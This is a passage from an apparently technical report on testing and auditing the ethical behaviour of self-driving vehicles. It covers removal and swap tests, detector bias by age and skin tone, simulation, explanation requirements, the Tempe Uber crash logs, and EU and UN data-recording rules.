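Cost functions are harder to check than rankings because they use continuous numbers. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes verifying a robot's "consequence engine", which simulates and scores the results of possible actions. The researchers converted the scores into logical comparisons of how severe an outcome was and whether a human or a robot suffered it. A developer could convert a planner's costs in the same way, but the proof would then apply only to the simplified version.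 In the invented cyclist example, the vehicle chose the wide pass over waiting because the pass had the lower score, 8 against 8.3. A model that recorded both scores only as "moderate" could not reproduce that choice.

The number of cases also grows quickly. With six plans instead of three, the example has about 16.8 million combinations, and a real vehicle's surroundings have far more than four relevant features. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) concluded that fully formal verification is probably unrealistic for complete, complex systems, partly because some of their components don't use symbols that a checker can reason about. Neural networks are an example. In the expert review *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, Fernández Llorca et al. (2025) observe that end-to-end learning is becoming the predominant approach to planning, so fewer vehicles may have a decision module like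 the one Dennis and colleagues verified.

Recent work has made model checking fast enough to run on a moving robot. *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (Chandler, Porr and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier attempt with a simulated car overtaking on a busy road. The check took about 20 milliseconds, but preparing the model and passing messages took about 3 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 42 metres. Chandler and colleagues removed most of this delay by building a small checker into a robot's code. The checker tests the claim that no safe path exists, and the counterexample it finds is a path the robot can follow.

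The method assumes that the surroundings stay still, that the sensor's errors stay within known limits and that the robot moves roughly as instructed. A cyclist and an oncoming car move, which breaks the first assumption. The result shows that a vehicle might one day check its plans as it drives, but the checker only looks for a way round obstacles and doesn't yet rank the paths ethically.

Researchers have mostly applied ethical verification to machines other than cars. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes work by Ghosh and Smith that classifies actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, with a drone as the case study. The examples published with *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) include a smart home, a person approaching a hazard, and an unmanned aircraft. The code for these examples is public, so outsiders can rerun the proofs. A car developer could let an assessor do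 the same under a confidentiality agreement.

### Removing an ethical term

In a removal test, the developer runs the planner through a set of scenes, deletes one ethical term or sets its weight to zero, runs the same scenes again and counts the decisions that changed. The test doesn't require a mathematical model of the software.

In the cyclist example, which uses invented risks, the narrow pass scores 10, the wide pass 8 and waiting 8.3 when everyone's risk counts equally and a second of delay counts as 1.0. The vehicle takes the wide pass because it has the lowest score. If the developer deletes the term for risk to people outside the vehicle, the scores become 0, 3 and 8.1, and the vehicle takes the narrow pass instead, which shows that the term influenced the decision.

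Suppose the planner also has a hard limit of 1.5 metres. That limit alone rules out the narrow pass, so the vehicle takes the wide pass with or without the term, and the removal test finds no change. If a second of delay counts as only 0.5, the term matters again: the vehicle waits with it and takes the wide pass without it. Developers should therefore remove safeguards both separately and together, in scenes with different amounts of time pressure. Otherwise they may discard a term as useless when another safeguard was masking its effect.

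A term is inert if removing it doesn't change the vehicle's decisions, even in scenes designed so that it should affect them. For a term about people outside the vehicle, such a scene needs at least two feasible paths that put different amounts of risk on those people. An empty road doesn't qualify, nor does a street so narrow that the vehicle can only wait. The developer cannot honestly cite an inert term as the way its policy affects driving.

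Changing a weight gradually provides more information than deleting it. In the example with no hard limit, and with delay at 1.0, the vehicle takes the wide pass when the weight on people outside is 1, but raising that weight by 7% would make it wait. An assessor would then want to know why the developer chose 1.

The developer also has to decide what counts as a changed decision before testing starts. A switch from waiting to passing clearly counts, but a 2-centimetre shift in the path probably shouldn't unless such shifts form a consistent pattern. Small shifts can add up, as they did for the Munich group's selfish and ethical planners. A developer could report both the number of changed manoeuvres and the average change in each person's clearance and risk.

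An end-to-end model may have no term to delete. The developer can instead train one version with the ethical selection of data, or the ethical penalty, and another without it. But even two networks trained on identical data can drive differently, because training usually involves random choices. To isolate the policy's effect, the developer has to train several networks of each kind and check that the differences between the two groups are larger than the differences within them. This is expensive for a large model, so a developer may only be willing to do it for a smaller version.

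A removal test shows that a term changes the vehicle's decisions, but not that it improves them. A badly written fairness term could send the vehicle closer to cyclists to equalise everyone's risk, so someone still has to judge the changed decisions. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) mentions one proposal, an "ethical Turing test" that compares a machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. For a developer's own policy, it would make more sense to have reviewers decide which option the policy requires before they see what the vehicle did.

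### Changing only the person

A policy that promises equal treatment needs a different test, called a swap test. The developer presents the same scene to the vehicle twice, changing only a person's age, sex, skin tone or use of a wheelchair. The vehicle should make the same decision both times, except where the policy allows a difference.

The easiest way to test a modular system is to change a label, such as a person's sex, in the data that reaches the planner. If that data has no field for sex, the planner passes trivially. It might still respond to height or walking speed, so the tester should also vary those within the ranges found in each group. Testing perception and the planner together requires two sets of sensor data that differ only in the person's appearance.

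Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, ran a large swap test on general-purpose language models, which some researchers want to use for driving decisions. They had reason to suspect bias because American drivers in an earlier study had yielded less readily to Black pedestrians, who waited 32% longer as a result. They had another model describe photographs of pedestrians about to cross in front of a car. They removed any mention of gender from the descriptions, which left 3,157 scenes, and then added one personal characteristic at a time. Each language model decided whether the vehicle should stop.

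One small model, Qwen-3, stopped for 61% of pedestrians described as female and for 92% when the text gave no gender. It stopped for only 10% of those described as paralysed. Llama-3.1 stopped for 95% of pedestrians described as paralysed, compared with at least 99.6% for every other description of disability. OpenAI's larger GPT-4o nearly always stopped. Most of its differences were not statistically significant, but there was a significant gap of about half a percentage point between religions.

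The figures for paralysed pedestrians may partly result from the test's design. The original photographs showed people starting to cross, so adding "paralysed" could produce a contradictory description, and a model might respond to the contradiction. The differences by gender are harder to explain this way.

Yoldas and colleagues could not run the same test on photographs, which would have required pictures of different people in the same place, position and light. Instead, they had image models classify each pedestrian and, separately, decide whether to stop. They compared only scenes in which the model had classified the person as wanting to cross and needing the car to stop. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of the people it classified as fair-skinned and for none of those it classified as dark-skinned. This is weaker evidence than a true swap would give, because the two groups appeared in different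 photographs, and the researchers acknowledge that the surroundings may have influenced the results. They had to leave out GPT-4o because it refused to classify people, which shows that a safeguard against profiling can make a fairness test harder to run.

None of the tested models was a production driving system, and most were small. The study shows that a developer who builds a general-purpose model into a vehicle needs to run a swap test, but it doesn't show how vehicles on the road behave. On average, the models chose to stop more often when the text gave no personal characteristics, so a developer could partly address the problem by filtering these out before the decision. There would be details to filter out, because the model that described the photographs mentioned the pedestrian's gender 258 times without being asked to.

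A vehicle can have legitimate reasons to treat people differently. It may need to wait longer for a wheelchair user who crosses slowly, and German law requires extra caution around children and older people. Before the test, the developer should write down which differences the policy allows. The policy should allow none based on skin tone, but it could allow extra caution based on age where its ethical requirements already permit it.

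The tester should count changed decisions as well as compare averages. Suppose that swapping a man for a woman makes the vehicle stop in 100 scenes where it would have driven on, and drive on in 100 where it would have stopped. The overall stopping rate stays the same, but the swap has changed 200 decisions. If the software has a random element, the tester should first run each scene twice without changes to measure how often decisions change by chance.

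### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a swap test finds no changed decision in n independent trials. If the true rate of changes is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with it, the tester sets that chance at 5%:

> **(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3**

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. The tester can state with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 trials with no changed decisions. One changed decision raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs about 47,000 trials to make the same claim.

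If a language model had made identical decisions in all 3,157 of Yoldas and colleagues' scenes, the result would have supported only the conclusion that no more than about 1 in 1,050 decisions depended on who the cyclist was. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 would matter for a large fleet. A thousand vehicles that each pass 50 cyclists a day make 50,000 such decisions, so about five a day would depend on who the cyclist was.

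The trials must be independent. Successive images in a recording show almost the same scene, so 30,000 images from 100 short recordings are closer to 100 trials than to 30,000. With 100 trials, the bound would be 3%.

A developer can also make the figure worthless by choosing easy scenes. Any sensible planner brakes for a pedestrian standing in the lane ten metres ahead, whoever it is, and doesn't brake for anyone on a distant pavement when the road is otherwise empty. Suppose 29,700 of 30,000 trials are like this and only 300 involve a close decision. A clean result still gives an overall bound of 1 in 10,000, but the bound for the close decisions is 3/300, or 1 in 100. The same arithmetic applies to a removal test that finds no change.

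Yoldas and colleagues' results may show this effect. Three of their four language models typically stopped almost 100% of the time, perhaps because the scenes already made it clear that the vehicle needed to stop. If a model always stops, testers cannot tell which pedestrians it would fail to stop for when stopping is optional.

For a planner with a cost function, the tester can find close decisions by looking for scenes where the best two options have similar scores, such as 8 and 8.3. For an end-to-end model, the tester can move the oncoming car a few metres at a time until the decision changes, then run the swap near that point. The tester should report results for these scenes separately, with their own sample size. An assessor should ask how the developer selected the scenes before considering the bound.

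### Whether perception detects everyone equally

A planner that gives everyone's risk the same weight can still treat people unequally. If the perception system misses someone, the planner's calculation leaves them out, and the vehicle acts as though the risk to that person were zero.

In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors, widely used in research, on 8,311 street images from four public datasets. Two people labelled the pedestrians' sex and age from their appearance, and a third helped to settle disagreements. One dataset already had labels for skin tone. The researchers left out pedestrians who were very small in the image or largely hidden, and counted a person as detected if the detector's box overlapped the correct one by more than half.

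The researchers later revised the study under the title *Bias Behind the Wheel*. The revision confirmed the large gap between children and adults but almost eliminated the gap that had given the first version its title:

| Average over eight detectors | First version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Children missed | 46.57% | 43.89% |
| Adults missed | 26.91% | 23.75% |
| Gap by age (percentage points) | 19.67 | 20.14 |
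| Gap by skin tone (percentage points) | 7.52 | 0.44 |

Two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, produced nearly all of the original skin-tone gap. In the first version, YOLOX missed 39% of dark-skinned pedestrians and 8% of light-skinned ones, and RetinaNet's gap was almost as large. On average, the other six detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians only about a quarter of a percentage point more often than light-skinned ones. In the revision's results for dry weather, both YOLOX and RetinaNet missed slightly fewer dark-skinned than light-skinned pedestrians, so the 7.52-point gap is no longer the study's finding. The gap between women and men was small in both versions.

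The finding on age is much better supported, although only 591 of the labelled pedestrians were children, against 19,524 adults. Li and colleagues checked whether this imbalance explained the result by keeping all the children and reducing the number of adults in steps to a fifth of the original. The gap in miss rates remained significant for every detector. Even Cascade R-CNN, one of the two most accurate, missed about 5% of adults and 27% of children in this check.

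Li and colleagues' main explanation is that detectors have trouble with people who occupy a small part of the image. A child 1.2 metres tall at a distance of 30 metres appears the same size in a camera image as a 1.8-metre adult at 45 metres. If a detector can only recognise people at that size or larger, a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h detects the child about 1.1 seconds later than the adult. Children would then get less protection, even if the developer never intended to treat them differently.

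The detectors missed 44% of children in single images, but a self-driving vehicle's miss rate may be lower because it sees a person in many successive images and may also have radar or laser sensors. If misses in successive images were independent, the chance of missing someone three times in a row would be 8.5% for a child and 1.3% for an adult. The child would then be more than six times as likely as the adult to be missed, compared with about twice as likely in a single image. Real misses aren't independent, because a child half hidden in one image is often half hidden in the next, so only tests of the complete system can show how large the gap between children and adults is.

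Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, studied posture and visibility in a much larger sample of 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. Like Li and colleagues, they tested eight detectors, including some of the same ones. They didn't compare ages or skin tones, so their study doesn't replicate the earlier result, but it found other gaps that matter for safety. At a moderate confidence threshold, the miss rate for people seen from the side, who are often crossing the road, was 3.0 percentage points higher than for people seen from the front and 6.3 points higher than for people seen from behind. The miss rate was also 6.8 points higher for people standing with their legs together, as many do while waiting to cross, than for people whose legs were apart or bent.

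Hiding part of the lower body, such as a knee or ankle, raised the miss rate by an average of 21.1 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for part of the head. This could add to the disadvantage for children, since a parked car hides more of a short person. The gaps remained when the researchers considered only people who appeared fairly large in the image, so apparent size doesn't explain all of them.

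The choice of confidence threshold has ethical consequences. A detector gives each possible pedestrian a score, and the system ignores those below the threshold. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues raised the threshold from 0 to 0.75, the miss rate of one detector, ALFNet, rose from 7% to 61%. With a low threshold, a detector finds more people but also produces false alarms, which can make the vehicle brake for shadows. An engineer who raises the threshold for a smoother ride may increase the danger to the people who are hardest to detect, even if nobody has changed the planner's ethical weights.

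The fairness studies by Li, Khoshkdahan, Yoldas and their colleagues tested research detectors or general-purpose models, so they cannot show whether vehicles on sale have the same gaps. Manufacturers may run similar tests on their production systems. A developer could find out whether its own vehicle has these gaps by measuring how far away it reliably detects adults, children, wheelchair users and cyclists, by day and by night, and could publish the results for each group. If the vehicle detects children later than adults, it could drive more slowly wherever children are likely, so that it can still stop in time.

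### Testing scenes that are too rare to wait for

Close decisions about cyclists are common enough to record on the road. Scenes where every option endangers someone are much rarer, and nobody should create them with real people. The developer can start with a recorded encounter and make it harder in simulation, for example by bringing an oncoming car closer, making the road wet and having the cyclist swerve. A search program can vary these conditions until no option leaves everyone safe.

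Such a search is good at finding failures, but it can't provide a failure rate or support the 3/n bound, because it deliberately picks scenes likely to cause failures. To get either, the tester has to define a range of difficult scenes and draw from it at random. An assessor should also keep some scenes secret, since a developer who knows them all can tune the planner to pass.

Testers who make a rare event common in simulation have to correct for this when they estimate how often the vehicle would fail on the road. Suppose a cyclist swerves by more than 50 centimetres in 1 of every 2,000 passes. The tester simulates 10,000 passes that all include such a swerve, and the vehicle leaves less than a metre of space in 200 of them, or 2%. The estimated failure rate on the road is 2% of 1 in 2,000, or 1 in 100,000 passes. If cyclists actually swerve four times as often, the rate is 1 in 25,000.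 The tester needs data from real streets to find out how often cyclists swerve, because the simulation can't provide it.

Removal and swap tests depend less on this correction, because testing whether an ethical term can change a decision in a dilemma doesn't require knowing how often that dilemma occurs. Comparing two versions of a planner in the same simulator also tends to be more reliable than estimating a crash rate, because many of the simulator's errors affect both versions equally. The comparison can still mislead if the simulator leaves out something the term responds to. In the Munich tests, for example, other road users never braked for the automated vehicle, which made slowing down look more dangerous than it probably is.

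The evidence a simulation can provide also depends on what input it gives the driving system. A simulation that gives the planner a perfect list of people and their positions can provide good evidence about the planner's choices but none about perception. Generating camera images can test the whole system, but the results may depend on how realistic the images are. Li and colleagues used real photographs partly because simple filters that imitate fog may not reproduce its effects. Swap tests have the same problem, since a difference in detection may come from the simulator rendering dark skin poorly at night.

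The developer can check the simulator by repeating track tests in it. Suppose the vehicle leaves an average of 1.50 metres when it passes a dummy cyclist 30 times on a track, but the simulator predicts 1.62 metres for the same passes. A simulated gap of 1.55 metres is then poor evidence that the vehicle meets a 1.5-metre requirement. The check also has to cover conditions like those in which the developer claims the vehicle meets the requirement, since a simulator that is accurate for dry roads may be inaccurate for rain.

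A developer can avoid some of these problems by combining real images with a planner run in simulation. The developer measures on real recordings how late and how inaccurately the car's perception detects each group of people, then adds those delays and errors to the positions the simulator gives the planner. If perception detects children 1.1 seconds later than adults, the planner also receives their positions 1.1 seconds later, and the tester can see how much less room or braking time children get. This would reveal unequal treatment that a proof about the planner or a swap of its input labels could not find.

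## What an explanation must contain, and what a modular system can supply

Tests before release show how a vehicle tends to behave over thousands of scenes, but people on the road usually ask about a single decision, such as why the vehicle waited behind a cyclist or hit a pedestrian. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) defines an explanation as intelligible information that gives a reason, or part of a reason, for an outcome. To count as evidence that a vehicle follows its ethics policy, an explanation must also be faithful, naming the factors that produced the decision. "The car waited to protect the cyclist" is intelligible and plausible, but it isn't faithful if the planner gave her safety no weight and waited only because the next traffic light was red.

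### Who asks, and what they need

Omeiza and colleagues divide the people who need explanations into end users (including pedestrians and cyclists), developers and technicians, and a group made up of regulators, auditors, accident investigators and insurers. Their needs differ in speed as well as detail:

| Who asks | Typical question | When they need an answer | What it has to contain |
|---|---|---|---|
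| Passenger | Why have we slowed down? | Within seconds | A few words about the cause |
| Cyclist | Why did it pass so close to me? | Days later, after a complaint | The gap, the alternatives and the requirement that applied |
| Engineer | Why did the planner reject the wide pass? | The same day | All inputs, costs and settings |
| Crash investigator | What did the system detect, and when did it react? | Within weeks | A timed sequence that survives the crash |
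| Regulator | Does it treat all cyclists like this? | At each review | Comparable records of many decisions |
| Court | Would another design have prevented the injury? | Often years later | Records that an expert can verify and nobody has altered |

Grouping passengers with cyclists hides a difference in when they can get an explanation. *Explainability*, Omeiza and Kunze's practical guidance published by the University of York, recommends that people be able to ask immediately what the vehicle has "seen", planned and done. A passenger can do this on a screen, but a cyclist can't, because ten seconds after passing her at 50 km/h the vehicle is about 90 metres ahead. She can only get an explanation later, and only if the developer has kept a record and can find it from the time and place.

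Sometimes the vehicle's record is the only account of a crash. Omeiza and colleagues cite an example from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, in which a self-driving vehicle with nobody inside hits a girl called Molly as she crosses a road alone. No one else sees the crash. Investigators would have to work out what happened from the vehicle's observations and the road rules and signs it acted on.

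IEEE 7001, a standard approved in 2021 by the engineers' association IEEE, defines levels of transparency for needs like these. It has a separate scale, from 0 (no transparency) to 5, for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For users, level 1 is documentation such as a manual. At level 3, a user can ask why the system has just done something and get a brief answer, and at level 4, the user can ask what it would do in a given situation. At level 5, the system explains its behaviour continuously and adapts the explanation to the user. For investigators, the higher levels require the recording of what happened to include the system's decisions and the reasons for them.

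The standard doesn't prescribe a level for vehicles. A developer could promise level 3 for passengers and level 5 for investigators, and an assessor could check that promise, unlike a general claim that the vehicles are transparent. But the levels mainly describe what information people can get. Under the standard, that information should also be honest, and a developer needs separate evidence to show that it is.

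### What explanations did for people in experiments

A fuller explanation can help people drive more safely but make them feel worse. In *Why Did My Car Just Do That?* (2015), Koo and colleagues put 64 people in a driving simulator with a car that braked automatically for hazards. Drivers heard what the car was doing ("The car is braking"), the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), both, or neither. Those who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly. Drivers preferred hearing only the reason. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings, possibly because they had more to take in. These people still had to drive, so the safety benefit may not carry over to passengers in a driverless vehicle, who can't act on the information, though it may make them feel better or worse.

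In *A Transparency Paradox?* (2025), by Omeiza and other Oxford researchers, 39 people rode as passengers in an immersive simulator and heard either specific or vague explanations. Specific explanations made them feel safer when the vehicle's perception made few errors. When perception made many errors, specific explanations revealed them and passengers became more anxious. A developer who measured success by passengers' comfort would therefore have a reason to keep explanations vague in the vehicles with the worst perception.

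A contrastive explanation gives the reason the vehicle did one thing rather than a stated alternative. Omeiza and Kunze describe a user study that compared contrastive explanations with plain reasons, answers to "what if" questions, and descriptions that gave no cause. The group given contrastive explanations consistently did best on tests of understanding, except in near-misses, and was the only group whose positive comments about trust increased. The type of explanation made the most difference in collisions and emergencies. Earlier research rarely used contrastive explanations. They appeared in only two of the 20 works that Omeiza and colleagues tabulated in 2021, and Omeiza was the lead author of both.

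None of these results shows that an explanation is true. Omeiza and Kunze point out that researchers on autonomous driving have mostly evaluated explanations through user studies, which measure qualities such as trust and understanding. A variant of the removal test can check faithfulness. If the vehicle was supposedly waiting for an oncoming car, the tester deletes that car from the saved data and runs the planner again. If the vehicle still waits, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

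### What the logs revealed about the Tempe crash

The best-known example of what a modular system's logs can reveal is a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. The vehicle was driving itself, with a human operator behind the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the system's data and published the result in 2019:

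| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Detected her by lidar (a laser sensor), classified her as "other" and predicted that she would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", and between predicting that she would stay still and that she would move along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
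| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in its path, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle fully in its path, and began a one-second pause before acting |
| 0.2 | Began to slow down and sounded an alarm |
| 0 | Hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

The system detected her early enough for the car to stop. The car was travelling at about 72 km/h when the system first classified her as a bicycle, roughly 50 metres away. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared from that speed stops in about 29 metres. The system didn't brake because it had not predicted that she would enter the car's path.

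The NTSB found that this happened because the system stopped using an object's earlier positions to predict its path whenever it changed the object's classification. Several seconds of data showed her moving steadily across the road, but each new classification made the system treat her as a newly detected object. Its design also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber's engineers deliberately added the one-second pause because false alarms could otherwise cause unnecessary hard braking. By the time the pause ended, braking could no longer prevent the collision, and in that situation the system was designed to slow gradually and sound an alarm instead of braking fully. Adding the pause meant accepting a slower reaction to real people in exchange for fewer false alarms, a choice much like setting a detector's confidence threshold. Had anyone compared the pause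 with a principle such as "Human life comes first", they would have had good reason to question it.

Investigators could reconstruct this because the data between perception and planning was readable. With only camera footage and a braking record, they would have known that the vehicle braked too late, but would have had to guess whether it had failed to detect her, misjudged her direction or delayed braking by design. The logs could show a one-second pause, but investigators needed Uber's account of the design to learn that the pause was intentional. After the crash, Uber removed the pause and changed how the system handled tracking histories.

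Even so, the NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. A detailed technical explanation helps to decide who is responsible, but isn't enough on its own.

### What perception and the planner should record

The Tempe crash shows that the perception module should record each object's history, including every change of classification and whether the system discarded earlier positions. A record of only the final classification, "bicycle", would have left out most of what went wrong.

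For each person or vehicle, perception should also record position, speed, the likely error in both, and how certain the classification is. A score such as "bicycle, 97%" means little unless the developer has checked that about 97% of the objects with that score are bicycles. Omeiza and Kunze recommend also reporting the vehicle's own position over time, so that growing errors become visible before they cause an accident. If the vehicle is 40 centimetres farther left than it calculates, it may cross the centre line while its log shows it inside the lane.

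People who don't appear in the record are harder to account for. If a cyclist is missing from the log, the perception system may have failed to detect her, or a parked van may have hidden her. A record of which areas the sensors couldn't see would help distinguish these cases. Raw images would help even more, because the perception system's list of objects can't include anyone it failed to detect. An investigator therefore needs at least some of the original sensor data.

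The planner's record should contain:

- the main options it considered, including those it rejected
- the ethical requirements that applied to each option, and whether the option met them
- the cost of each option, separated into risk to each person, delay and other terms
- the smallest realistic change that would have led to a different choice.

The rejected options matter because different people ask about different alternatives. The cyclist may want to know why the vehicle followed her instead of passing with plenty of room, while the driver behind may want to know why it didn't squeeze past. Nobody can answer either question from a log that contains only the chosen path.

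Engineers can calculate the last item after the drive if they have saved the planner's inputs, software version and settings. They rerun the decision with one fact changed. If the planner uses random numbers, they also need to have saved the random seed, or the result may differ by chance.

Storage should rarely be an obstacle. A planner that evaluates 500 paths ten times a second and stores 20 four-byte numbers for each would produce about 1.4 gigabytes an hour. Storing only the best narrow pass, the best wide pass and the best way of waiting would reduce this to about 9 megabytes. Images take far more space, so a developer might keep them for only a few days unless someone complains or a crash occurs.

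A modular system can supply all of this without a separate explanation model. However, its perception module usually contains neural networks, and the record won't show why a network classified a shape as a bicycle.

### The cyclist decision in full and in one sentence

Suppose the vehicle is 30 metres behind the cyclist when it decides to wait. The centre line is broken, so the vehicle could lawfully cross it if the road ahead were clear enough. The costs below use the same invented risks as before, with everyone's risk counting equally and each second of delay counting as 0.5. The developer also requires the vehicle, after overtaking, to be back in its lane at least 4 seconds before it would meet oncoming traffic.

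| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Software | Planner version 8.2, weights for town driving |
| Cyclist | Bicycle (97%), 30 m ahead, 18 km/h, sideways position accurate to 10 cm, tracked without a break for 6 s |
| Oncoming car | Car (99%), 170 m ahead, 50 km/h, tracked without a break for 3 s |
| Out of view | Pavement behind a parked van on the right |
| Narrow pass | Gap of 0.9 m, breaks the 1.5 m requirement, cost 10 |
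| Wide pass | Gap of 1.6 m, back in lane only 1.1 s before meeting the car, breaks the 4 s requirement, cost 8 |
| Wait | Delay of 8 s, breaks no requirement, cost 4.3 |
| Choice | Wait |
| What would have changed it | Oncoming car at least 250 m away: wide pass |

The last entry follows from the speeds. During the wide pass, which takes about 5 seconds, the vehicle and the oncoming car, each travelling at 50 km/h, together cover about 139 metres. That leaves 31 metres between them, which they cover in 1.1 seconds. A margin of 4 seconds needs 111 metres instead of 31, for a total of 250. The engineer still has to rerun the planner to confirm the result, because the costs also change when the oncoming car is farther away: the wide pass is less risky and the wait is longer.

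For the cyclist, the record can be reduced to one sentence:

> The vehicle stayed behind you instead of overtaking because passing you with 1.5 metres of clearance would have brought it too close to an oncoming car. That car was 170 metres away, and overtaking would have required at least 250 metres.

An explanation for the driver behind would instead need to contrast waiting with squeezing past, which would have left the cyclist only 0.9 metres of clearance. The passenger probably needs only "Waiting for oncoming traffic".

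Software can produce such sentences by filling in templates from the record. Omeiza and Kunze describe a similar method that arranges road rules, observations and actions in a tree and follows different paths through it to answer different types of question. Because the text contains only what is in the record, this method is less likely to invent a plausible reason than a program that writes freely.

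A remaining problem is that the vehicle in this example had more than one sufficient reason to wait. It would still wait without the 4-second requirement, because 4.3 is less than 8, so removing that requirement alone would not reveal its effect. A full explanation for an engineer or assessor should mention both reasons.

The sentence can also accurately report why the vehicle acted but misdescribe the road. If the oncoming car was really 260 metres away and perception misjudged the distance, the vehicle did wait for the reason given, but that reason was mistaken. The record helps expose such an error only if an investigator can compare it with other evidence, such as the saved images or footage from another vehicle's camera.

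### What the rules require a vehicle to record

The law requires the system to record much less. As adopted in 2022, the European Commission's regulation on fully automated vehicles lists 17 occurrences that the system must record, including activation, the start and end of emergency operation, a detected collision, system failures, lane changes and intentional lane crossings. For each one, the system must store the type, date, time, position and software version, along with the "reason for the occurrence, as appropriate".

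The regulation doesn't define what counts as a reason. "Slow road user ahead" might satisfy it, and so might a code number that only the manufacturer can interpret. Neither would show which alternatives the planner had rejected or how it had scored them.

For the cyclist, the bigger problem is that there may be no occurrence to explain:

- Waiting is not on the list.
- The narrow pass isn't either, because the vehicle stays in its lane.
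- The wide pass involves an intentional lane crossing, but the system has to keep this entry only if an emergency operation, a detected collision, an aborted lane change or a crash-recorder trigger follows within 30 seconds.

Therefore, if a vehicle passed every cyclist in a town at 90 centimetres but hit none of them and never had to react to an emergency, this part of the regulation would not require it to keep any evidence of those passes.

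The regulation also allows a timing error of one second, in which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 14 metres. In the Tempe crash, the last second included the end of the pause, the alarm and the start of slowing. A record that met only these rules might have contained the start of emergency operation and a detected collision, both with the same timestamp. The system must preserve their order, but the record would omit the five seconds of changing classifications.

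The recommended storage capacity is 2,500 timestamps, which should cover six months of use at about 14 a day. If a vehicle saved one timestamp for each of 50 cyclists a day, it would fill that space in 50 days. When the storage is full, the system overwrites the oldest entries first, subject to the rules on how long data must stay available.

Vehicles also carry conventional event data recorders, but these are a poor substitute. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, explain that such recorders typically save data only when a crash is severe enough to deploy the airbags, so a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist may leave no record. When a recorder is triggered, the EU regulation requires that investigators be able to retrieve the automated system's entries from the previous 30 seconds alongside the recorder's data. That extract must omit the date, the time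 of day and anything that identifies the vehicle or its owner. This protects privacy but makes the extract harder to match with roadside camera footage.

The UN's new rules go further by including a Data Storage System for Automated Driving, which Chen and Hynd compare to an aircraft's black box. One part keeps time-stamped entries, such as whether the automated system was in control and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. The other starts saving a continuous series of data when an event such as a collision triggers it. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* lists vehicle movements and sensor information among these data.

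The UN requirements now also include images. In April 2026 the responsible working group received a proposal to make them mandatory from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and it later accepted the change. That window would have covered the whole Tempe sequence from the first radar detection, but it might miss the decision to pass a cyclist. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h takes 9 seconds to reach a cyclist who is 80 metres ahead and riding at 18 km/h. If it commits to passing her at that distance and then hits her, the images begin 2 seconds after the decision.

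Chen and Hynd, who advised the British government on which data the UN system should store, wanted investigators to be able to spot inconsistencies between the system's intended actions, its actual actions and the manufacturer's claims in its safety case. An ethics assessor needs to make nearly the same comparison. They also tried to limit the recording burden on manufacturers, and sorted the data into "must haves" and "nice to haves". The rules may still change, because UN Regulation 185, which contains them, is not yet in force and the working group has already listed data storage among the existing items that need amendment or improvement.

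After a collision, an investigator with these UN data would probably know how the vehicle moved, which system was driving and what the cameras saw. Neither the EU list nor the published summaries of the UN rules mention rejected options, the scores the planner gave them, the weights in use or the ethical requirements it checked. The investigator could show that the vehicle had passed the cyclist at 0.9 metres, but not whether the planner had chosen that gap to save time or had planned a gap of 1.6 metres from a wrong estimate of her position. The first would mean that the policy had not influenced the planner as it should, and the second would be a perception failure. The investigator would need the developer's own logs to tell which had happened.

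### The ethical black box

Winfield and Jirotka proposed a more demanding recorder in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017). They argued that every robot and autonomous system should carry the equivalent of a flight recorder, which would continuously save sensor data and relevant internal state data. They expected that accident investigators would still have to interview witnesses and interpret the recorder's data.

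Continuous recording would capture uneventful close passes because it doesn't need a trigger. Recording the internal state could also supply the planner's reasons. But "relevant" is vague enough that a manufacturer could exclude costs and rejected options. The decision record for the cyclist is one way to make the proposal specific enough to test. An assessor could pick 20 encounters at random, ask for the record of each and count how many records contained every item.

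Britain's National Physical Laboratory similarly advised the UK's law reformers that investigators should be able to interrogate an automated system after an incident, and that the system should store key data from before, during and after the event. Omeiza and Kunze, who quote this advice, complain that the consultation paper didn't turn it into detailed requirements.

A better recorder also raises the question of who controls it. In the Tempe investigation, the NTSB depended on Uber for data and for help in understanding them. The EU regulation requires the data it covers to be protected against manipulation, but a developer's additional logs don't automatically get the same protection. As an inexpensive safeguard, the developer could calculate a digital fingerprint of each day's logs and send it to an outside body. The logs would stay private, but any later change to them would alter the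 fingerprint. This wouldn't stop a developer from recording something false in the first place.

### Whether a good crash record would be enough

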